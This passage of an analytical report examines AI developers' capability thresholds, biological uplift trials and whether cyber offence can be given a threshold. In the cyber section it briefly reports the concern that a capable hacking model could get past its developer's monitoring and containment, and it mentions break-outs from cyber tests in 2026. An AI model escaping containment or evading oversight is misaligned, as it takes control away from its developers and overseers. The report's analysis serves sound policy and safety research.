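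The hardest guess is how to convert a test score into a probability. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists, and without one a developer cannot feed its evaluations into the network in a way that others could check. They also think that statistics cannot settle what risk is intolerable and that society has to decide. The phishing example ends at an opened email, and the network would need several more nodes to reach a catastrophe.

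Even so, the approach weakens the case for waiting until a threat model is complete. Jackson and colleagues argue that if developers break thresholds into parts and track each one across several scenarios, no scenario has to be perfect from the start. A developer could leave a node nearly blank, give it a wide range of probabilities, and check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If the risk is intolerable across the whole range, the developer knows enough to act. If it is intolerable in only part of the range, the developer has found the question it most needs to research.

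One proposed test is to check whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. A network that passed such tests would deserve some trust, but nobody has yet built one good enough to support a binding threshold.

### Whether the early lines helped

Early thresholds seem to have helped most where people had to keep applying them. Readers and staff found ambiguities in Anthropic's research threshold when they tried to work out what would meet it, and the company's wording on advanced weapons became more specific over a similar period. By contrast, a year after withdrawing its persuasion category, OpenAI was still at an early stage in its work on manipulation.

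This comparison is suggestive at best. A company can watch its own researchers every day, but it sees only part of what happens when people use its models to manipulate others. It also has commercial reasons to study how much AI is speeding up its work. These differences could explain the progress even if setting a threshold had no effect.

Autonomous replication is the sceptics' strongest example. Anthropic learned that its first threshold was in the wrong place, but it could have learned that through ordinary research without promising anything. Withdrawing a threshold also gives people less reason to believe in the company's next one. On the other hand, Anthropic had been open about setting the threshold before it understood the threat. Supporters of provisional thresholds would want it to replace a bad threshold with a checkpoint and give its reasons, as it did.

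Anthropic attributed the April and July changes to questions about what the wording meant, not to a new experiment or incident. The threshold was useful because it made people think harder about what they feared, but the revisions are not evidence that anyone had learned how likely that harm was.

Manipulation is the closest to a fair test of whether setting thresholds early helps, because Google DeepMind has a threshold for it and OpenAI does not. If Google DeepMind is the first to publish a threat model that specifies the obstacle, along with a test that predicts real changes in behaviour, that would support setting thresholds early. If both companies are equally vague in a few years, the threshold will have added little. With only two companies to compare, the reasons they give for any progress would matter as much as which company made it first.

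The research threshold could be checked more directly by having independent assessors apply its February, April and July definitions to the same confidential evidence, without knowing what Anthropic had concluded. If the assessors agreed more often under the later versions, the revisions made the threshold clearer. If they disagreed just as much but said "not crossed" more often, the revisions mainly raised the threshold.

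## Whether uplift can be measured well enough to trigger an obligation

Even when a threat model specifies the attacker, the obstacle and the harm, the developer has to find out how much AI changes the attacker's chances of success. Researchers have tried hardest to measure this for biological weapons. They give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Published results range from a fourfold improvement to none, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

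### Differences and ratios

Some researchers report uplift as the difference between the chances of success with and without the model, p₁ − p₀, and others as their ratio, p₁ / p₀. A model that is more worrying than another by one measure can be less worrying by the other, as these invented figures show.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, on a hard task | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |
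| Model B, on an easier task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

If 1,000 people attempted each task, model A would add 40 successes and model B would add 200, even though model A looks twice as bad by ratio.

A risk threshold requires the difference between success rates with and without the model, because multiplying that difference by the number of attempts gives the added risk. The ratio of the two rates is more useful when the test task is much easier than the real one. If a model triples success at a task that 2 percent of people can do, it might also triple success at one that only one person in 10,000 can do, but nobody would expect it to add four percentage points there. A trial on the easier task cannot test the assumption that the ratio is the same for both.

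A ratio also has a ceiling. If 40 percent of people succeed without AI, even a perfect model could raise success only 2.5-fold, so a fivefold threshold could never be reached.

Small gains at each step of a project can compound into a large gain overall. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance at each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70 percent, the chance of finishing is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A test of any single step would show a 1.4-fold gain, while the gain for the whole project is more than fivefold. If the steps are not independent, and everyone who can do one can do them all, the overall gain is also 1.4-fold. Real projects presumably fall between these extremes, because a person who is careful at one step tends to be careful at the others.

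### Uplift over what

Developers measure uplift against different baselines, such as the tools available in 2021 or the best models of 2023. A company that cares about marginal risk would compare its model with other models available today.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline tools | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 8 points | 5 |
| Best models of 2023 | 4% | 6 points | 2.5 |
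| Best rival model today | 9% | 1 point | 1.1 |

A fivefold trigger would be met only under the first baseline. The last baseline is also a problem because it changes with each new model. If every model is 1.2 times as helpful as the one before, none of them will look alarming, but the total gain after nine generations will be more than fivefold.

Anthropic reports that, in the written trial described below, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold over the internet alone. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had raised them 1.53-fold in an earlier round. Measured against Sonnet 3.7 instead of the internet alone, the uplift from Opus 4 would be only about 1.65-fold.

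A fixed 2021 baseline avoids the drift, but researchers can only approximate it by keeping AI away from the control group. That group may still have an advantage over 2021 novices, because some participants may use AI anyway and all of them may have learned from it before. The largest laboratory trial also stopped the control group from posting questions on forums or messaging anyone, to keep out human help. Novices in 2021 could do both, so that control group may have been at a disadvantage.

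Anthropic had a different mismatch in 2025. It defined success relative to the tools available in 2023, including early chatbots, but its control group had only basic internet resources. This could have overstated the uplift, though probably not by much, because trials with 2023 models found that they made little difference.

### Trials with written plans and computer-based tasks

The best known of those early trials is a red-team exercise that RAND published in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least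 that large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A trial by OpenAI with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Both results are now dated, since RAND's teams also used older models, from summer 2023.

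Anthropic's 2025 trial had a similar design and a very different result. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25 percent (± 13) for the control group, 42 percent (± 11) for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent (± 13) for the group with Claude Opus 4.

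Anthropic had set two trigger values in advance. Uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of fivefold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53-fold, below the first value, but Anthropic considered it close enough to support its precautionary safeguards.

With so few participants, the ratio is very uncertain. If the two averages were at opposite ends of their ranges, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both trigger values. The upper trigger also ran into the ceiling problem, because no model could exceed a fourfold ratio once the control group had scored 25 percent. Anthropic's lower trigger was the useful one because it could still distinguish the two models.

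The largest ratio comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices worked on eight sets of hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where the two groups could be compared.

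The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so novices with AI still got roughly five in six answers wrong. The relative gain is large but the absolute level is low, which is the same disagreement as in the first table. Two smaller problems were that a few participants found some of the questions posted online, and that everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

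### Trials in a real laboratory

A plan on paper can't show whether someone could carry it out. Anthropic ran a first laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. When most of the control group succeeds, a model has little room to help.

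At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five without. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The uplift was therefore threefold after one attempt and 1.33-fold after two, and most attackers would presumably get a second try. Even the first-attempt result is weak evidence, because if AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

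The strongest evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters removed. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that together resemble a dual-use procedure. They received training in safety and in using AI, but no protocols or other instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

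The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favored the AI group. Its members succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. They also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people finished. With it, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

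| Trial and outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, score for a written plan (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy at a computer | about 5% | about 17% | about 12 points | 4.16 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, two attempts | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 |
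| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because they measure different abilities in different people. The table illustrates the problem, since the tiny Los Alamos pilot ranks first by difference and the computer-based study ranks first by ratio.

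### Why paper and laboratory disagree

An AI can do most of a written task, whereas a person has to carry out laboratory work themselves. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a participant could have done better by copying the model's answer. A trial like this partly measures the model's own ability, and participants sometimes make its answers worse.

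The two kinds of trial are also scored differently, which explains some of the gap between their results. Anthropic's trial gave partial credit for written plans, so a participant could score 63 percent with a plan that would have failed. Every plan, with or without AI, contained at least one critical failure, so counting only workable plans would have shown no successes in either group and no measurable uplift. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was all-or-nothing, but their step-by-step results, which are closer to partial credit, favour AI.

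Novices may also be bad at getting help from AI. Benchmark questions come from experts who know the right terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped.

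The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and find hard to put into words. If lacking it were the main obstacle, better models might never help novices much, and a developer could treat inexperience as a lasting safeguard.

A later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio makes this much less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, a problem that a computer can solve. The original trial recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both materials and method right in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success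 rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent suggested by the original coding.

The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The 41 percent is an upper bound, because nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done at the bench if they had chosen well. But bad advice is an obstacle that disappears as models improve. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest routes to it need only basic laboratory skills.

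### What a non-significant result rules out

The laboratory trial's confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. The trial therefore does not establish that AI gave novices no uplift.

Suppose, for illustration, that a framework required its developer to add safeguards at either twofold or fivefold uplift. The trial's implications would depend on which threshold the framework used and on who had the burden of proof.

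| Trigger (illustrative) | Inside the interval? | If the developer must act only on proof | If the developer must act unless it can rule the uplift out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Yes | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| Fivefold | No | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |

The result is inconclusive for a twofold trigger, but informative and reassuring for a fivefold one, at least about mid-2025 models and these tasks. Anthropic's 2.8-fold line is only just outside the interval. Active Site, which ran the trial, reaches a similar conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with some confidence that there was no large effect and some signs of a modest one.

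The answer changes again if the trigger is a difference in success rates rather than a ratio. By a rough calculation, the trial is compatible with anything from about nine fewer successes per 100 people to about six more. A developer could therefore rule out a fivefold increase, but not five extra successes per 100 attempts.

The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed about the trial predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both groups overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, which should make people cautious about thresholds that rest on expert guesses about novices. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

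### Sample size, delay and safe stand-ins

Larger trials would narrow the interval, but the number of participants needed rises quickly when success is rare. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed without AI, and the researchers want a 95 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A standard approximation gives the number of people they need in each group.

| Effect to detect | With the usual 5% significance level | With a stricter 0.5% level |
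|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (5% to 25%) | about 75 | about 115 |
| Twofold (5% to 10%) | about 715 | about 1,090 |

The laboratory trial was about the size needed to detect a fivefold effect. Its participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of roughly 23,000 paid hours. Reliably detecting a doubling would take more than 200,000 hours. Few developers have run even small trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic.

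More funding could make a trial larger, but it could not remove the delay that lets results go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February. Participants started using two new models that became available during the trial, so the results for "AI" cover a mixture of models. Some of the advice that had held people back was already out of date when Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026.

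*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a formula to past trials, relating each model's scores to the uplift it gave, and run a new trial only when the formula predicted a worrying amount of uplift. This would make testing much faster. But fitting the formula requires many past trials, and there are only a handful, most of them tiny and all with different tasks. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models score near the maximum. As early as 2025, Anthropic considered one virology test saturated because even its older model beat the experts.

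Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the trial needs a substitute task that is harmless even when it goes wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the task should also resemble something a real attacker would do, break into separate segments so that one failure doesn't end the trial, produce results that observers can measure objectively, and be hard enough that hardly anyone succeeds without AI.

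A task can fail that last requirement by being too easy or too hard. Their own task was too easy, since most of the control group eventually finished it, while hardly anybody in either group finished the one Hong and colleagues used. Ideally a task would be nearly impossible without AI and quite feasible with it, but to choose such a task, a researcher would already need to know how much the AI helps.

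Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should stop pursuing statistical significance and focus on describing where people get stuck and how AI helps them continue. This is good advice for building a threat model, which needs to identify the obstacle that AI removes, but it is less useful for a binding threshold, which eventually requires a yes-or-no answer. The step-by-step records in the larger trial are a reasonable compromise because they show where people stopped and also provide more data for statistical analysis.

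### Proposals for a common measure

Three proposals from 2026 try to make the trials comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) starts with the inconsistent use of "uplift". RAND researchers use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model to the next. Many capability thresholds also don't specify whether the comparison group already has access to AI. The paper adapts 33 guidelines from medicine, psychology and other fields with a long history of randomized trials. These include fixing the model version and checking whether the control group cheated.

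Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT propose the ratio as the standard measure. They want every trial to test people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, which would show whether the person adds anything. They would base a trial's size on the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they give fivefold as an example. When a trial finds no significant difference, they would require an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude an effect of that size. They are right to require this test, because a result that is not significant does not show that there was no uplift.

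Their handling of a zero baseline is less convincing. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they would flag the result for the highest level of scrutiny. In a trial with five people in each group, one lucky success in the treatment group could raise that flag.

Of the three proposals, only the one by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, comes with a large trial. They had 527 people with a little relevant education write attack plans across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some worked without it, and some wrote a plan alone and then revised it with the model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

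To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10 percent of the scale, and appear both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise one. Only the improvement in the radiological domain met these criteria. Amazon then added safeguards aimed at that domain, tested again, and found that the model no longer met them. Measured uplift can evidently trigger action when someone has set the criteria in advance.

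The rule is strict, though. An attacker needs only one of the two kinds of help, and in the chemical scenarios the model did help people improve the operational side of existing plans. The 10 percent requirement also excludes small absolute gains, however large the ratio. Applying the two size tests to the same results shows how much the proposals differ.

| Result | At least fivefold? | At least 10% of the scale? |
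|---|---|---|
| 1% to 6% (invented) | Yes | No |
| 40% to 60% (invented) | No | Yes |
| 25% to 63% (Anthropic's trial of Opus 4) | No | Yes |

They also disagree about how strictly to guard against false alarms. The guidelines would accept a new claim that AI caused an effect only at a significance level of 0.5 percent, instead of the usual 5 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5 percent level and warn against strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once, arguing that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues apply such a correction. These choices follow from different purposes, since researchers building reliable science want few false discoveries, while a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to act on weaker evidence.

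All three recommend comparing people who have the model with people who don't, reporting the size of the effect, and settling the criteria before collecting the data. A developer could adopt those practices now and publish both the ratio and the difference, with intervals, so that readers could apply whichever test they prefer.

Even with a shared measure, the hardest step would be converting success at a stand-in task into the likelihood of an attack. Anthropic says its best estimates of real-world uplift depend on a probabilistic model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a useful first attempt at the conversion, but it is based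 on judgement and no trial has tested it.

The trials also concentrate on novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers, and that even a small gain could matter for a well-equipped group. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological fields, though none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped them grow cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited experienced biologists. None of the laboratory trials here tested a 2026 model, and none measured how well the same participants did first on a written plan and then at the bench. If the people with the best plans also did best in the laboratory,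 developers could rely on written trials, which take days instead of months. If they didn't, a high written score would justify running the slower laboratory trial but would be a poor basis for an obligation by itself.

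## Whether dual-use capability can be given a threshold: the case of cyber offence

Trials of biological uplift measure what an attacker gains from AI, but in computer security the defender gains too. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never intended. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, while a defender can write a patch to remove it. Both have to find the flaw first, so a test of how well a model finds flaws can't show whether it will make the world's software safer or less safe.

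Biological knowledge is also dual-use, since what helps to develop a drug can also help to make a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have biological thresholds, so dual use can't be the only obstacle to setting one for cyber offence. The two fields differ in how far the good use can offset the bad. When Anthropic explained its 2025 threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, it said there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger. With software there is at least some reason to expect this, since a patch can reach millions of computers within days.

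### Ability, access and repair

Arguments about cyber thresholds often merge three questions: what a model can do, who gets to use it, and whether defenders can repair software as fast as attackers exploit it. Testing a model answers only the first. Access depends on the company's decisions and on whether anyone steals the model or builds a similar one. Repair depends mostly on people outside the AI industry, such as the volunteers who maintain free software and the hospitals and factories that must install the updates.

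Offensive capability alone doesn't determine how long an organization is exposed to attack, because exposure also depends on how quickly the organization patches. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0, attackers have a working exploit on day E, and a typical organization installs the patch later, on day D. The organization is then exposed for D − E days.

| | Exploit ready (E) | Patch installed (D) | Days exposed |
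|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 |
| AI makes both sides twice as fast | Day 5 | Day 15 | 10 |
| AI mainly helps attackers | Day 1 | Day 25 | 24 |
| AI helps attackers, but updates install automatically | Day 1 | Day 3 | 2 |

The same model, with the same test score, could produce any of the last three rows. E may already be close to zero for some flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's testing, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. One example can't establish that this is typical, but if it is, exposure to published flaws depends almost entirely on how quickly people install updates.

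The calculation leaves out zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. No patch exists for a zero-day, so the outcome depends on whether a defender or an attacker finds it first.

Developers learn very little about repair from the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that even cyber ranges, which are simulated networks and among the more realistic tests, have no defenders. A Bayesian network like the one Jackson and colleagues drew for phishing could include defenders, but someone would still have to guess how fast they work.

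### Where the developers draw the line

According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have largely converged on two dangerous abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human involvement. The details vary a good deal. The table combines the Forum's comparison, as of January 2026, with the tiers OpenAI published in May.

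| Developer and level | Who attacks | What the model must make possible | Where defenders come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (Tier 2) | Small organizations, in Tier 2 only | Automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Whole operations must work against "reasonably hardened" targets |
| OpenAI, Critical (Tier 3) | The model, with little or no human direction | Zero-day exploits for many critical systems, or new attack strategies | Targets must be hardened |
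| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add expected harm at severe scale | Perhaps in the estimate of harm |
| Meta, 2025 framework | The model, automatically | Breaking into a well-protected company network, or exploiting zero-days in popular software | Exploits must come before defenders can find and patch the flaw |
| Amazon | Someone moderately skilled | Finding new high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Not stated |
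| Microsoft, High | Someone with low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Not stated |

OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of its older Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The new Tier 1 covers models that offer no more help than public resources do, or that give real technical help to attacks using known methods. The two documents differ more in the safeguards they require at each level. The Preparedness Framework attaches specific safeguards to High, including a duty to contribute to better defensive tools and policies. The newer framework relies on a general rule against releasing a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and does not list safeguards for each tier.

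They also count harm differently. A thousand attacks costing $5 million each would total $5 billion. None would come near the newer framework's $1 billion threshold for a single incident, and the total would fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the older definition. A steady rise in ordinary attacks could therefore do a lot of damage without clearly meeting either set of figures.

That is awkward, because OpenAI's main stated reason for the High threshold is that automation could multiply ordinary attacks and upset the balance between offence and defence. The threshold measures only ability, so a model can cross it even if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. OpenAI's second reason doesn't depend on the balance. A model that hacks well and can work for long periods without direction might get past the company's own monitoring and containment, however well others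 patch their systems. The break-outs from cyber tests in the summer of 2026 made this worry much less theoretical.

Google DeepMind's threshold comes closer to measuring net effect, since it requires additional expected harm. It would do so fully only if the estimate subtracted the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model, and the wording doesn't specify this. Meta's zero-day threshold was the only one in the comparison whose definition included the race between attackers and defenders. Testers would have needed to know how quickly defenders work, which is hard to establish, but the definition was based on the right quantity. Meta has since replaced that framework.

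Phrases such as "reasonably hardened" have a similar but weaker effect. As ordinary security improves, a model has to do more to count as dangerous. But two testers may disagree about what such a phrase means. The Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus on what good security practice is, and none of the companies has specified how much uplift is "significant". The Forum also notes that the frameworks mostly concern unskilled attackers and contain little about expert, well-funded groups, who may gain less from AI but can do the most harm.

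### Anthropic's missing row

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and explicitly declined to set a threshold. Anthropic thought a model that could automate sophisticated, destructive attacks might need stronger safeguards, but that by the time such a model existed, there might be evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders were using similar abilities. It promised to consult experts, run tests before or after release, and consider giving some users more access than others. The Forum's comparison includes this entry among the industry's thresholds, even though Anthropic declined to set one.

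Anthropic removed the entry for cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version still has no cyber threshold. The Risk Report it published that February gives its general criteria for choosing priority threats, which include the likely damage, whether AI plays a clear role, how the threat compares with historical precedents, and how hard it would be to get early warning. The report mentions cyberattacks as a subject for the company's threat intelligence research, which monitors how people misuse its models. Anthropic may have reasoned that cyberattacks happen every day, so a change should show up early, and that past ones have done far less damage than a pandemic. This is an inference, because the company did not explain why it removed the entry, though it could easily have done so.

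ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, observes that the second Risk Report has no chapter or rating for offensive hacking, although hacking drove more of the report's changes than anything else. It influenced the company's monitoring, its rules on keeping customer data, and its defences against rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. Anthropic had also held a model back from general release because of its hacking ability. Yet the company's main safety policy requires no argued assessment of that ability. This weakens the case for replacing thresholds with Risk Reports, because the company can leave out the argument that readers would need to examine.

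The framework Anthropic published to comply with California's SB 53 does cover cyber offence and has a tiered system for judging a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk among four catastrophic risks for legislation to address, with compulsory testing, disclosure and independent evaluation for the largest developers. Yet Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law, so it is hard to see why that policy should omit a risk serious enough for legislation. The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic thinks a rule on hacking works only if it also applies to its competitors.

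### Attack and defence in 2026

In 2025 it was reasonable to wait and see whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. There is now some evidence, and it suggests that attackers are gaining more, but it doesn't settle the question.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combine automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The Centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This fits OpenAI's concern at the High level, a larger volume of familiar attacks, much better than its concern at the Critical level. However, a rise in attempts doesn't show how many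 succeeded, how much they cost, or how many failed because defenders were also using AI.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and found people using AI in the later, more complex stages of an attack, with less human involvement than before. It studied the cases with enough detail, so they may not be typical even of the attackers it caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) tries to estimate uplift from real cases by judging how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. It argues that commentators pay too much attention to AI that writes exploits, since the greater danger is that attackers can carry out every stage faster and with fewer resources. If so, a threshold based mainly on zero-days may measure the wrong ability. But nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI to check the estimated uplift, and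 a company that sees only its own users cannot observe what defenders gained.

The number of known security flaws has more than doubled in a year. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, when the total was under 50,000.

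Even a doubling in recorded flaws would not show that people are twice as badly off. Most of these flaws were presumably in the software already, and somebody can fix a flaw once it is recorded. A single flaw in a widely used program can also matter more than a thousand in obscure programs. However, the harm could be greater than it appears, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn, and counts of attacks leave out those that no one has noticed.

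The figures look worst for repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. This is good evidence that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, at least in this programme, but it does not show that attackers know about the other 96 percent. Some of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Until somebody else's model also finds it, a flaw that only Anthropic and the maintainer know about is no more dangerous than it was before Anthropic found it.

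The figures suggest that AI has sped up attacks and the discovery of flaws more than it has sped up repair. None of them measures the total damage from cyberattacks, or what that total would have been without AI. The figures give little support to the hope, reasonable in 2025, that defensive use of AI would make safeguards unnecessary.

### A threshold that restricts access

The argument that dual use rules out a threshold is roughly that a threshold should mark the point at which risk rises, but a hacking score doesn't determine whether risk rises or falls. On this view, any line drawn on the score is arbitrary, and a company that withholds a model because of it may be depriving defenders of a useful tool.

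This is a good argument against a threshold that triggers a ban, but a much weaker one against a threshold that limits who may use the capability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an illustration for companies rather than a recommendation, shows how such a rule could work. The August 2025 text sets the threshold at the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer must have strong security against theft before it builds a model at that level, and before release it must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking capabilities. Other customers can still use the model for everything else. The rule requires a measurement of capability and a judgement that the capability is dangerous in the wrong hands, but not an estimate of net harm.

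Anthropic arrived at something similar without a threshold. It at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In April 2026 it gave access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and later announced that it would expand access to about 150 more organizations (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In June it split the next version into Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. When Fable 5 detects a potentially high-risk use, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (ITPro, *Anthropic just launched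 Claude Fable 5*).

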